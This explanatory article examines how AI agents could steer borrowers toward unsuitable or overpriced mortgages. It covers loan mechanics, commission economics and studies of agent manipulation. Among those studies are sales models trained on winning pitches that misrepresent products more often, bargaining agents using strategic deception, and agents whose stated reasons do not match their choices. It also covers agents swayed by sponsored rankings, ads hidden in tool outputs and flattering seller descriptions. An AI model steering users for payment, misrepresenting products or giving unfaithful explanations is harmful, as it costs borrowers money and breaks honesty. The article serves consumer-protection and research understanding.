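# AI agents that steer borrowers toward unsuitable mortgages and loans

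## What counts as steering a borrower into an unsuitable loan?

In consumer lending, steering means guiding a borrower toward a product because it pays the intermediary, when a product better suited to the borrower was available. The intermediary is a person or service between borrower and lender that influences which loan the borrower chooses, such as a mortgage broker, a comparison website or, more recently, an AI agent. People now ask AI agents how much they can afford, which homes fit their budget and which lender to approach. Many of the companies that run these agents earn money when the user borrows.

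In the strict sense, an AI agent is software that pursues a goal with little human direction and can look up information, operate other programs and act on the results. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field for the US research nonprofit FinRegLab, notes that people in finance also use the word for chatbots that only give advice. Both can steer borrowers, because even a chatbot that cannot submit a loan application can name one lender and leave out another.

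### How a mortgage works

A mortgage is a loan for buying a home that lets the lender take and sell the home if the borrower stops paying. The principal is the amount owed, the interest rate is the percentage of the principal charged each year, and the term is the time allowed for repaying the loan, commonly 30 years in the United States. The buyer normally makes a down payment, which is the part of the home's price paid from savings. If the down payment is less than 20% of the price, lenders usually require mortgage insurance, according to *Getting and Maintaining a Mortgage*, a guide for US credit union members. The borrower pays for this insurance, which protects the lender.

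With a fixed rate, the monthly payment of principal and interest stays the same for the whole term. The formula is:

M = P × r(1 + r)^n ÷ ((1 + r)^n − 1)

M is the monthly payment, P the principal, r the monthly interest rate (the yearly rate divided by 12) and n the number of monthly payments. For a $300,000 loan at 6.75% over 30 years, r is 0.005625 and n is 360, so (1 + r)^n is about 7.533 and M is about $1,946. In the first month, $1,687.50 of the payment is interest and only about $258 reduces the debt. Over 30 years the borrower pays back roughly $700,000. The 6.75% rate is close to the 2025 US mortgage average of 6.6%, which LendingTree, a US loan comparison company, reports in its *Form 10-K* (annual report).

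An adjustable-rate mortgage usually starts with a lower rate, which stays fixed for some years and then moves with the market. The monthly payment can then rise a lot, and can even double, according to *Understand the different kinds of loans available*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main US regulator of consumer finance. The CFPB suggests considering such a loan if, for example, you plan to move before the initial fixed-rate period ends. Nearly 90% of homebuyers avoid this risk by choosing a 30-year fixed rate, according to Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders.

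A lender may add an origination fee for processing the loan, and may offer "points", an upfront payment in exchange for a lower rate. One point is 1% of the loan. The CFPB's *Your home loan toolkit* (2015), a guide for homebuyers, also lists features that cost the borrower nothing until later. A balloon payment is a large sum usually due at the end of the loan. A prepayment penalty is a charge for repaying early, and it can apply even when the borrower sells the home.

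### Who takes part, and who pays them

The lender supplies the money and earns interest and fees. The borrower may deal directly with a loan officer, who often works for one lender, or with a mortgage broker. The CFPB's *What is the difference between a mortgage lender and a mortgage broker?* explains that a broker looks for loans among different lenders and does not lend money. Some companies act as both lender and broker.

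Lenders can pay loan officers and brokers a salary, a fixed amount per loan, a fixed percentage of the loan amount or a combination, according to the CFPB's *How does a mortgage loan officer or broker get paid?*. Federal law forbids commissions that vary with the terms of the mortgage but allows a percentage of the loan amount, so loan officers and brokers can still earn more from a larger loan. NerdWallet's *Mortgage Brokers vs. Loan Officers* puts a typical broker's fee at 1% to 2% of the loan, or $3,000 to $6,000 on $300,000. Either the borrower or the lender pays this fee, never both.

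Comparison sites often earn their money before anyone knows whether the borrower will get a good mortgage, or any mortgage. LendingTree, for example, generally collects a "match fee" from lenders in its network of about 770 partners when it passes them a consumer's request. Other sites charge lenders per click, per application or per sale, and often let them bid for a better position, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024), a policy statement on steering by digital intermediaries. The National Consumer Law Center's page on *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024) records that the agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, but it remains a useful description of how the business works.

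Property portals, where people look for homes, can earn money at several stages of the same purchase. Zillow, the most visited portal in the United States, sells advertising to real estate agents and runs an invitation-only programme whose members pay when a sale closes. It also owns a lender, Zillow Home Loans, and connects borrowers with other lenders through a marketplace, according to Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* (2026). Zillow Home Loans also offers BuyAbility, a tool buyers can use to set their budget. Mortgages are a small but growing part of the business. Zillow Group (2026) reported $199 million in mortgage revenue for 2025, up 37% from the previous year, compared with $1,704 million in residential revenue.

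A payment to an intermediary that depends on the borrower's choice is a commission, whether the contract calls it a referral fee, a paid lead or a revenue share. It creates a conflict of interest when the intermediary gains from advice that is worse for the borrower. If every lender paid the same flat fee, a broker would have no financial reason to prefer one lender over another, but would still have a reason to prefer that the borrower take a loan now instead of waiting.

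### One household, two loans

A hypothetical household earns $7,000 a month before tax and pays $400 a month on a car and a student loan. It is choosing between a home that needs a $300,000 loan and one that needs a $400,000 loan, both at a fixed 6.75% over 30 years.

| Monthly amounts | $300,000 loan | $400,000 loan |
|---|---|---|
| Principal and interest | $1,946 | $2,594 |
| Property tax and insurance | $500 | $600 |
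| Other debts | $400 | $400 |
| Total | $2,846 | $3,594 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 41% | 51% |

The debt-to-income ratio in the last row is total monthly debt payments, including housing costs, divided by gross monthly income. The CFPB's *What is a debt-to-income ratio?* describes it as one way lenders measure a borrower's ability to manage the payments, and notes that limits vary by lender and product. A common maximum is 43%, and borrowers with ratios below 36% have a better chance of getting an affordable rate, according to WTOP's *What Is Debt-to-Income Ratio?* (2026). Only the smaller loan meets the 43% benchmark.

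Other benchmarks produce different results. The CFPB toolkit cites a lending rule of thumb that the total home payment, including tax and insurance, should be at most 28% of gross income. Here the payment is 35% of income for the smaller loan and 46% for the larger, so both exceed the limit. A separate CFPB worksheet suggests keeping mortgage debt at 28% to 35% of income, which may count only principal and interest. By that measure, the smaller loan is within the range at 28% and the larger is above it at 37%. An intermediary who wants to reassure a borrower therefore has some choice of benchmark.

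The ratio also generally leaves out groceries, gas and utilities, as Wells Fargo's *DTI* notes, and it leaves out child care and medical costs too. The CFPB's toolkit instead has the borrower subtract every debt payment from after-tax income. If this household takes home $5,500 a month, the smaller loan leaves $2,654 for everything else and the larger leaves $1,906. Whether $1,906 is enough depends on the size of the household.

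The ratio also leaves out savings and the stability of the income. If part of the $7,000 is overtime and gross pay falls by a fifth, the ratio on the smaller loan rises from 41% to 51%, the figure that made the larger loan look excessive. A household with a year's expenses in the bank could keep making payments, but one that spent its last savings on the down payment might miss one within weeks.

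The ratio also leaves out future rate rises. Suppose an agent offers the household $300,000 at an adjustable rate that starts at 5.75%. The monthly payment is $1,751 and the ratio is 38%, which looks safer than the fixed loan. Five years later the household still owes about $278,000. If the rate then rises to 8.75%, the payment increases to about $2,288 and the ratio to 46%, assuming the same income.

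### Unaffordable, unsuitable and overpriced loans

Complaints about bad loans tend to run together three harms that have different causes and call for different evidence.

A loan is unaffordable if the borrower cannot keep up the payments from expected income without hardship. The $400,000 loan would be unaffordable for many households like the one above. The ratio is a warning sign of unaffordability, not a definition of it. US lenders must generally check that a borrower is able to repay. According to the CFPB's homebuyer toolkit, however, in most cases a lender can consider only that ability, not whether the borrower will be comfortable.

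A loan is unsuitable if it fits the borrower's needs and circumstances worse than an available alternative, even if the borrower can afford the payments. In the toolkit's example, a borrower with a $180,000 loan pays $675 in points to lower the rate from 5% to 4.875%. This saves $14 a month, so it takes about four years to recover the money. That makes sense for a family that expects to stay for decades, but a family that moves after two years gets back only $336. Both families can afford the loan, so the adviser can't tell them apart by checking their income and has to ask how long they plan to stay.

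An overpriced loan is the right kind of loan at too high a price. If the invented household borrows its $300,000 at 7.25% when another lender would have offered the same loan at 6.75%, it pays about $101 more each month, or about $36,000 over the full term. Its debt-to-income ratio rises only from 41% to 42%, so it may never miss a payment, and it may never learn that it overpaid.

One loan can involve all of these harms, and a complaint now before a US court alleges two of them. In a *Consolidated Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) against Zillow, five borrowers allege that the company gave human real estate agents leads on homebuyers in exchange for the agents sending those buyers to Zillow Home Loans. One borrower, Araba Armstrong, alleges that her agent led her to believe she had to use that lender. She says she later found that she qualified for federal and state programmes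 for first-time buyers, which the agent had not mentioned. If that is accurate, her loan was unsuitable. She also alleges that she overpaid, which is a claim about price and does not require her to show that she could not afford the loan. By July 2026 the court had dismissed several of the plaintiffs' earlier claims, including breach of fiduciary duty.

### Steering, honest error and discrimination

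A recommendation counts as steering only if the payment to the intermediary influenced it and a better option for the borrower was available. A bad loan alone does not prove steering, because the invented household might insist on the $400,000 loan after an adviser has recommended the smaller one and explained why.

In one example in the CFPB circular, a lender pays a comparison site only if the site produces at least 1,000 applications within 14 days. On day 13, the site becomes more likely to send people to that lender until it reaches that number. Borrowers on day 13 have the same needs as those on day 3, but the payment changes the advice they get. The agency did not count advertising that is clearly separate from the results, such as a banner, as part of this problem. Readers can recognise a banner as an advertisement, but a paid position inside a ranking looks like a judgement about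 the loan.

An agent with no commission at stake can still recommend an unsuitable loan by mistake. It may misread a fee, rely on an outdated rate or never ask how long the borrower plans to stay in the home. Quick and colleagues cite tests in which the best language model reached 73.5% accuracy in analysing 200-page commercial credit agreements, and no model scored above 48.3% on open-ended questions that an entry-level finance analyst should be able to answer. Those figures date from 2025, and newer models have since appeared.

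It is hard to tell error from steering in a single conversation. Over many conversations, careless mistakes should favour the lender that pays the highest commission only some of the time, while steering should tend to favour it. Even a consistent tendency is not conclusive, since a language model might favour a lender simply because the lender's name is common in its training data. A better test keeps the borrower and the loans the same and changes only the commission.

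Discrimination in loan approval is a separate wrong, in which a lender refuses an applicant or offers worse terms because of race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. It may involve no intermediary or commission. Steering usually happens earlier, while the borrower is deciding where to apply, and it can affect anyone. The two can overlap, as in the CFPB's example of a bidding system that determines which offers to present to consumers with certain demographic characteristics. In US housing law, "steering" also means guiding homebuyers toward or away from neighbourhoods because of their race.

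### Who runs the agent, and who pays for it

The deployer is the company that runs an AI agent for users and sets its instructions, whether or not it trained the underlying model. Quick and colleagues distinguish uses of AI that financial companies drive from uses that depend on consumers choosing a tool themselves. Borrowers will find it more useful to ask who the deployer is and where its money comes from. Agents fall into four kinds on that basis.

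A lender's own assistant is the easiest case to understand, because the lender pays for it and profits from the loans it helps sell. A borrower who opens a bank's app can expect to hear about that bank's mortgages. The risk is mostly that the assistant leaves things out, such as a cheaper loan elsewhere or advice to borrow less.

Steering is harder to recognize when the agent belongs to a marketplace or property portal, because the agent appears to compare loans. The CFPB's circular, which covered chatbots as well as websites and apps, described tools that ask for a consumer's preferences and then present a product as a "match" even though another fits better. Asking the questions creates the impression of impartial advice. If the company deploying the agent also owns a lender, that lender's loans may be among the options.

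The deployer of a general chatbot may earn money from advertisements or from partner companies whose apps work inside the conversation, even though the chatbot was not built to sell loans. Quick and colleagues describe reports from July 2025 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the shopping platform Shopify were developing a way to buy goods directly in the chatbot, with merchants expected to pay OpenAI a commission. That plan concerned shops, but lenders could pay for loan referrals in the same way.

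If users pay for the agent, its deployer can make money without taking commissions. This removes the most obvious reason to steer borrowers, provided the deployer does not also collect referral fees from lenders. The agent can still recommend an unsuitable loan by mistake. Households short of money may also be the least able to pay for its advice, even though they may have the most to lose from a bad loan.

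## How can an agent profit from recommending the wrong loan without the user noticing?

The overpriced loan in the earlier example, at 7.25% instead of 6.75%, costs the household about $101 more a month, or $36,300 over the full term. Suppose the more expensive lender pays the agent's deployer $3,000 more than the cheaper one does. This invented figure is 1% of the loan, the low end of a typical broker's fee. Many borrowers sell or refinance long before the term ends, but the household's extra payments exceed the deployer's extra $3,000 after 30 months.

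A dollar due decades from now is worth less than a dollar today, so the extra payments, discounted at 6.75% a year, are worth about $15,500 at the start of the loan. The borrower makes these payments to the lender, or to whoever owns the loan later. If the household keeps the loan, the lender can pay $3,000 to win the customer and still gain much more than it spent.

### When steering pays

The economists Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model an adviser who recommends one of two products, A or B. The adviser knows more than the customer about which product fits, and puts the probability that A fits better at q. Each firm pays a commission if the customer buys its product, f_A for one and f_B for the other. The adviser also loses an amount w whenever the customer ends up with the worse match. The adviser recommends A whenever q is at least

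q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) ÷ 2w

If the commissions are equal, the cutoff is 1/2 and the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to fit. If A pays $3,000 more and w is $10,000, the cutoff falls to 0.35, so the adviser recommends A even when 65% sure that B is better. If w is $3,000 or less, the cutoff reaches zero and the adviser recommends A to everyone.

The loss w can come from a fine, from losing a licence or future customers, or from the adviser's own concern for the customer. Leaving personal concern aside, an adviser who knows that B is better still profits from recommending A when

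extra commission > chance of detection × penalty + lost reputation

Lost reputation here means the future business the adviser can expect to lose by steering this customer. The table applies the condition to the $3,000 commission, with invented values for the other terms. In the last row, the only penalty is refunding the household's $36,300.

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Lost reputation | Expected cost | Profit from steering |
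|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $500 | $5,500 | −$2,500 |
| 5% | $36,300 | $500 | $2,315 | $685 |

A full refund would deter steering only if the chance of detection were close to 7% or higher.

Commissions affect advice in this model only when firms pay different amounts. Two equally efficient firms competing for the adviser's favour end up paying the same, so high commissions do not always distort advice. A more efficient firm can afford to pay more, so a commission sometimes directs customers to the product that costs less to supply. But the main version of the model assumes that the adviser always prefers a sale to no sale, so it cannot show how often an adviser should tell a household to borrow less or wait. It also assumes that customers expect some bias and pay less for the product as a result, which a borrower who believes an AI agent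 is neutral would not do.

The deployer of an AI agent collects the commission and bears most of the risk. A human broker's conscience might stop them from steering a client. Language models differ in how far they follow instructions to steer, and the deployer chooses which model to use. A dissatisfied client may expose the advice one broker gave to one household, whereas a leaked system prompt could expose the steering in every conversation at once. That risk should make a large company cautious, but a start-up that expects to close or sell itself within a year has less to lose. In Inderst and Ottaviani's analysis of licence loss, commissions rise when the adviser's future profits matter less.

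Lenders also sell through their own staff. *Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2008) examines this case. A salesperson has to find customers and then advise them, and the bonus that rewards finding customers also tempts the salesperson to sell to people who should not buy. In the simplest version of the model, the firm can prevent this by paying a base salary of at least b(1 − ψ) ÷ ψ, where b is the bonus and ψ is the chance that the firm detects a bad sale. The salary must be at least equal to the bonus if that chance is 50%, and at least nine times the bonus if it is 10%. Good advice is therefore expensive when bad sales are hard to detect, and firms tolerate some misselling to save on pay.

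A firm doesn't have to pay software a bonus to look for customers. In the same model, a firm that sells without a separate salesperson sets a higher standard of advice, so replacing loan officers with an AI agent could in principle reduce misselling. That advantage may disappear if the firm trains the agent on completed sales, because the same reward would again cover both winning customers and advising them.

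### Loans the lender does not keep

A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower stops paying, so it has a reason to reject unaffordable loans even when an intermediary recommends them. But many lenders sell their loans to investors soon after making them. Suppose an unaffordable loan carries an extra 4% chance of a default that would cost its owner $75,000. That adds $3,000 to the owner's expected loss, which the lender passes to the investor by selling the loan.

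Investors can anticipate careless lending and pay less for loans in general. But if the price is already set, the lender receives the same amount for a careless loan as for a careful one. Inderst and Ottaviani show that as a lender resells a larger share of its loans, its standard of advice falls and its sales bonuses grow relative to salaries. They assume that the original lender remains liable for misselling, so it still has some reason to be careful. They cite US mortgages as an example, where finance companies were more likely than banks to sell their loans. Bank loan officers also seemed more likely to earn a fixed salary, though Inderst and Ottaviani call that evidence casual.

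Keeping the loan gives a lender no reason to avoid overcharging. If the household repays its 7.25% mortgage on time, the lender earns more than it would have from the 6.75% one.

### What the borrower cannot see

Whether a borrower notices a bad recommendation depends on information asymmetry, meaning that the intermediary knows relevant things the borrower does not. Most of these gaps in knowledge existed before AI.

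Borrowers seldom know which loans an adviser considered. Human brokers have always worked with a limited set of lenders, but a comparison website at least shows a page of offers. In *TourMart*, a study of simulated travel agents, Liu (2026) points out that a chatbot can reduce that page to one sentence of advice. An AI agent could also be more open about its search than a broker, since it could easily keep a complete record and show it on request, but the deployer decides whether it does.

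Borrowers already found it hard to learn what each lender paid a human broker, and AI can increase the number of companies that collect money. The company that deploys the agent may receive a referral fee, and so may the operator of an outside service that the agent consults. The deployer may not know what that operator earns.

A language model can explain why it ranked one loan first, but the explanation may not match what drove the choice. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, asked a shopping agent to satisfy two preferences without ranking them, such as a light laptop with a long battery life. Among the products it inspected, the agent bought the one that did best on the preference listed first in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. It then said that the user wanted to prioritise that preference. A borrower who asks for "a low monthly payment and a low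 total cost" could receive an equally confident reason based on a priority they never expressed.

AI probably increases the intermediary's information advantage most by giving it more knowledge of the borrower. A broker sees payslips and a credit report, and may hear that the borrower's lease ends in three weeks. An agent that someone has used for months may also know about a divorce, a new job or a fear of rejection. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, report that personalised advertisements in ChatGPT may draw on past chats.

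A good adviser needs some of this information, because the right mortgage depends on how long the family will stay and how secure its income is. But the same information can indicate who is in a hurry and who is unlikely to compare offers. Whether steering is profitable depends on the individual borrower, so a deployer could recommend the best loan to people who would check and the loan that pays the deployer more to people who would not.

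Finally, nobody knows on the day of signing how the loan will turn out. An intermediary can learn from thousands of loans, while the borrower sees only one and never learns how a different loan would have worked out. An AI agent creates a written record of its advice, which a conversation in a broker's office usually does not, but the borrower still has to wait just as long to see how the loan turns out. By the time a payment becomes unaffordable, the deployer may have replaced both the model and the system prompt, and an investigator may be unable to repeat the conversation.

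### Instructions and training

The simplest way for a deployer to steer borrowers is to write a preference for certain lenders into the system prompt, which the user doesn't see. The deployer might instruct the model to mention a certain lender first, or list what each lender pays and instruct the model to consider revenue.

In a simulated travel agency, Liu had a language model write a sales message after telling it that the agency earned commissions. A second model, playing the traveller, rated this message and a plain list of facts about the same trip for fit, trust, risk and urgency. A fixed formula turned the ratings into a decision. The sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points over the list with one model as the traveller and by 3.50 points with another.

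These numbers are hard to transfer to mortgages. Liu used 143 cases in which the decision was already close, so the effect across all travellers would be smaller. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the commission from that of the sales message, which may persuade more than a list of facts even when no commission is involved. Liu's criticism of the usual company data is more broadly useful. Bookings can rise whether the agent finds better matches or pushes worse ones, so a deployer that tracks only sales may not know that its agent steers customers.

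Training can make an agent's advice misleading even when no one instructs it to mislead. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small language models write sales pitches for electronics. Simulated buyers chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained the models on the winning ones. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the buyers' comments. After that version, one model's pitches beat those of its untrained version about 56% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. When the other model was trained on the winning pitches alone, its sales barely improved, but its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%.

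These rates are low, and the products were not loans, but the models had instructions to stay truthful and no financial incentive to favour a brand. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining agents, also reports strategic deception and warns of the risk when companies train agents to maximise financial gain. A lender that trained its agent on completed applications could get similar results. Someone who later read the system prompt would find nothing improper, because the tendency would lie in the model's trained parameters.

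### The list of loans and its order

A deployer can also steer borrowers without changing the model, by restricting which loans it can search. Suppose the agent's database contains only lenders that pay referral fees, and the best offer among them is 7.25%, while a lender outside the database offers 6.75%. The agent can compare every loan in the database carefully and truthfully report that 7.25% is the lowest rate it found. The model would pass a test of its honesty, because the deployer steered the user when it chose the lenders. The user can discover the better rate only by looking elsewhere.

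Even when the list is complete, its order can influence the choice. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed shopping agents eight products in two rows of four and shuffled the positions. All three models in the main experiment favoured the top row, though they preferred different columns. The estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would choose a product at the top left almost nine times as often as an identical one at the bottom right. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, which also persisted when they received the products as plain data instead of a web page.

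Li and colleagues found that newer models were also vulnerable. They built mock online marketplaces in which exactly one product best met the user's request. With little time to reason, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol bought that product in every run when the marketplace was neutral. That fell to 63.3% of runs when the marketplace displayed sponsored products prominently, and to 75% when the search ranking favoured the marketplace's preferred products.

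Another experiment suggests that prominence affects how agents judge a product as well as whether they look at it. The researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they opened the page in all 60 runs and bought the product in 48.

A visible "Sponsored" label usually makes agents less likely to choose a product, as Allouah and colleagues found. In *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), a study of how agents choose software tools, the label reduced selection of a promoted tool by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models. A marketplace that wants to sell influence over agents therefore has a reason to offer prominent positions and keep the labels inconspicuous.

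Steering through rank can happen without anyone planning it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a platform that sells top positions to the highest bidders while agents prefer whatever comes first. Both the platform and the sellers learn that this is profitable, even if neither understands the agents' bias. A borrower who receives a single recommendation from an agent may never learn that the loan was at the top of a list, and can't scroll past it as they could on a comparison site.

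### Advertisements in tools and answers

Agents often get information by calling outside software (tools). A mortgage agent might call one tool for current rates and another for property taxes. Many tools connect to AI models through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The company that operates a tool can put advertisements in the data the tool returns. The agent's model receives the advertisement, along with any label identifying it as one, and selects what to pass on to the user.

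In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues searched public MCP servers for advertising (*Ads for Agents*, 2026). Of the 101,363 servers they could open, only 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of it. They collected 6,499 advertisements from 226 of those servers. Only 9.3% of the advertisements had an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% gave none of the five kinds of information the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name. Almost 65% of the links hid their destination, most often behind a redirect on the operator's own website.

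The advertisements also varied with what the user seemed to want. When the researchers repeated a question, the two sets of advertisements had an overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the subject but changing the purpose, for example by adding an intention to buy, lowered the overlap by 0.40, while the labelling stayed the same. If a mortgage tool worked this way, someone asking how refinancing works and someone ready to refinance could receive different paid links with equally poor disclosure.

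Most of the paid links whose source the researchers could identify were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if the user buys. An affiliate link does not prove steering, because the tool may have returned the same result without it. Clearly sponsored insertions, which can change the results or their order, accounted for only 197 advertisements on nine servers. But the researchers could not examine almost 160,000 servers that require a login, which would probably include any private connection between a lender and a deployer. The researchers identified 173 advertising networks that target AI agents, which suggests that many companies expect this market to grow.

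The deployer can also sell advertising space in its own product. Qiu and Mei report that, as of May 2026, the major AI services with ads kept them visibly separate from the model's answer. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot placed them below the response, and Google placed them above, below or sometimes within its AI-generated search summaries.

Researchers have proposed designs that would integrate advertising much more closely, including some in which advertisers bid to influence the next word or passage as the answer is being written. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, object that readers may not recognise the resulting advertisements and that the model may invent claims about the product. They propose that the model write an answer without advertising and that the platform then insert prewritten, labelled advertisements between passages.

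Advertisers in this design bid on broad subjects, so they do not need to see the user's question. The platform estimates the probability that each subject matches each position in the answer, multiplies each bid by that probability, and adds the results. If a lender bids $20 for "mortgages" and $2 for "furniture", and the probabilities for a position are 70% and 10%, that position is worth $14.20 to the lender. The platform chooses the combination of advertisements with the highest total value and charges each winner the value that the other advertisers lose because it is included.

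Separation keeps the bids out of the answer's wording, but it does not help if the deployer has already removed better loans from the database. Users may not accept it either. In a small survey by Xu and colleagues, 64.6% of 48 participants considered advertisements in AI responses unacceptable, and 4.2% considered them acceptable.

An agent's answer can serve a lender without naming it. Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of commercial influence. In a mortgage conversation, an agent can name a particular lender, describe adjustable rates as "flexible" while saying little about the risk, direct the user to an application form before they have compared offers, or, over many conversations, encourage the user to want a larger home. Users can easily see a banner ad, but they can detect a slightly more favourable description of adjustable rates only by comparing it with the answer the agent would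 have given without a lender's payment, and only the deployer can easily produce both answers.

### Descriptions written for agents

Sellers can also try to influence an agent by changing how they describe their products. This is steering in the strict sense only if the deployer gains from the choice. But a deployer that earns a fee on every referral has less reason to filter out misleading descriptions.

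Wang tested whether praise alone affects which tool a model chooses. Two small OpenAI models had to choose between two tools for the same task, one of which was described with phrases such as "world-class" and "popular". Combining four kinds of praise raised selection of the praised tool by about 43 percentage points. Praise never led the models to choose a tool that lacked the necessary language or geographic coverage. It did increase selection of tools whose numerical limits were too low, in one model from 16% of trials to 51%.

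That difference matters for loans because their terms are mostly numbers. An agent might reliably reject a lender that does not operate in the borrower's state but still overlook a high fee in a flattering description. Wang's preregistered experiments covered only two small models, and stronger models may handle numbers better.

Allouah and colleagues found smaller effects with larger models. They used an AI system to rewrite product descriptions, which raised the products' market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points. Only a quarter of the individual experiments showed a significant gain.

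*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing text to improve a product's position in AI-generated rankings. The most effective methods repeatedly tested new wording on the live system, which any patient lender with access to an agent could do. A language model judge could distinguish every effective method from ordinary text, so deployers could screen for these edits. Borrowers normally see only the agent's summary and have no original description to check.

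### Would repeat business and rival agents stop it?

Competition is less likely to prevent steering in mortgages than in products that people buy often and can judge soon afterwards, because most people take out a mortgage only a few times in their lives. In principle, an intermediary that gives bad advice should lose customers, and a borrower can now ask a second agent to check the first one's recommendation in minutes. If enough borrowers did so, lenders and deployers would gain more by offering good loans than by steering.

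Suppose 5% of steered borrowers eventually notice, and 20% of borrowers would otherwise return for another mortgage that earns the deployer $3,000. The expected loss of repeat business is $30 per steered borrower, compared with an immediate gain of $3,000. The deployer of a general chatbot has more to lose, because people use it every day for other purposes and may abandon it if someone discovers the steering and it becomes a scandal.

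Reviews have a similar weakness because borrowers tend to write them soon after taking out the loan, when they can judge whether the agent was quick and polite but not how the loan will turn out. A well-known name doesn't guarantee good advice either. In *Misconduct in Credence Good Markets*, Brown and Minor (2012) studied complaints about US insurance agents and found that those who worked exclusively for large, well-known insurers were more likely than independent agents to receive a justified complaint, although they did much less business. More experienced agents also attracted more complaints per year. One explanation the researchers offer is that agents can exploit the trust that a brand or their own skill brings. These findings may not apply to mortgages, and complaints include only the problems that customers noticed.

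Checking the offer with a rival agent is more promising, especially for catching overpriced loans. A household that shows a second agent its 7.25% offer and asks for the same loan at a lower rate may find the 6.75% lender before signing. An unsuitable type of loan is harder to catch, because the second agent also needs to ask about the family's plans. The second agent must also be independent of the first, because two agents that search the same marketplace or earn fees from the same lenders may make the same recommendation.

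Theory does not settle whether such agents help consumers on balance. In the model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a shopping assistant sometimes lowers the platform's profit and leaves consumers better off, and sometimes raises the platform's profit and leaves consumers worse off, depending on how sellers and the platform respond.

The experiments by Li and colleagues are closer to a practical test, since their agents earned no commission and worked only for the user. Across five families of models, these agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in neutral marketplaces, but in only 17.3% when the marketplaces combined eight steering techniques. The marketplaces never favoured the best product, so the test was harsher than a market where the best loan is sometimes the sponsored one. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate from 51.7% to 90% in a marketplace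 with about 70 products per task. With 2,112 products, however, the same model failed in all 50 runs and never looked beyond the first of 88 pages of results.

Newer models did better than older ones in these tests, so independent agents may become a check on steering. They will mainly protect the borrowers who use them. A household that has found a home, faces a deadline and trusts its first agent may never ask for a second opinion, and that agent may be able to infer from the conversation that the household is unlikely to ask.

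## What happened when human brokers had the same incentives?

For years, US lenders paid mortgage brokers more for arranging loans at higher interest rates. The extra payment, called the yield spread premium, gave brokers much the same incentive as the invented $3,000 commission in the previous section. Economists have since studied the loans brokers arranged under it and looked for similar behaviour in other countries.

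### The yield spread premium

At least once a day, lenders sent brokers a rate sheet, which borrowers never saw, showing what the lender would pay the broker for a loan at each interest rate. *Diagnosing Consumer Confusion and Sub-Optimal Shopping Effort* (Woodward and Hall, 2012) reproduces one from April 2000. For a loan with 60 days to close, the lender paid the broker 2.25% of the principal if the borrower accepted a rate of 8.875%, and 0.25% if the rate was 8.25%. On a $100,000 loan, the higher rate earned the broker $2,000 more and cost the borrower about $44 more a month.

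The premium had a legitimate use. A borrower short of cash could accept a higher rate and let the lender's payment cover the broker's fee. As with points, whether this saved money depended on how long the borrower kept the loan. The trade was fair only if the broker cut the cash charge by the amount of the premium, and nothing forced brokers to do that.

In an example that Woodward and Hall consider representative, the broker's work cost $2,400 and the lender paid the broker a $2,300 premium. A well-informed borrower would have paid the remaining $100, but this one paid $1,800 in eight charges, including $25 for faxes and $50 for preparing a payment table. The broker collected $4,100 in total. The settlement papers listed the premium, but the borrower received them at closing, long after agreeing to the loan.

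US law now forbids such payments, but lenders can still recover their selling costs by charging a higher rate. Woodward and Hall note that a lender selling its own loans has never had to disclose its internal equivalent of the premium.

### What borrowers lost by asking too few brokers

Woodward and Hall studied 1,525 brokered loans from six weeks in 2001. All were 30-year fixed-rate loans for buying a home, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency, insured the lenders against default. Brokers therefore had no reason to charge more for a risky borrower. Their charges still varied widely, averaging $4,111 on an average loan of about $113,000. At the median, Black and Latino borrowers paid over $900 more than otherwise similar white borrowers. Arranging a $200,000 loan cost borrowers about $2,800 more than arranging a $100,000 loan, although the larger loan involves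 little extra work.

To estimate what more shopping would have saved, the researchers treated the search for a broker as an auction. Brokers undercut each other until only one remains, and the borrower pays an amount equal to the costs of the last one to drop out. Let B be the share of brokers who could arrange the loan for a given amount or less. The chance that the borrower pays no more than that amount is B² with two brokers and 3B² − 2B³ with three. If half of all brokers could arrange the loan for $2,400 or less, the borrower's chance of paying no more than $2,400 is 25% with two brokers and 50% with three.

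Woodward and Hall estimated brokers' costs from their actual charges, assuming that each borrower had consulted two brokers. They calculated that consulting a third would have saved a typical borrower $981 on a $100,000 loan and $1,866 on a $200,000 loan. They doubt that people would knowingly give up so much to avoid one more conversation, and conclude that borrowers did not understand how the market worked, though they cannot rule out that people simply hate haggling. The estimate also depends on similar borrowers costing a broker about the same to serve.

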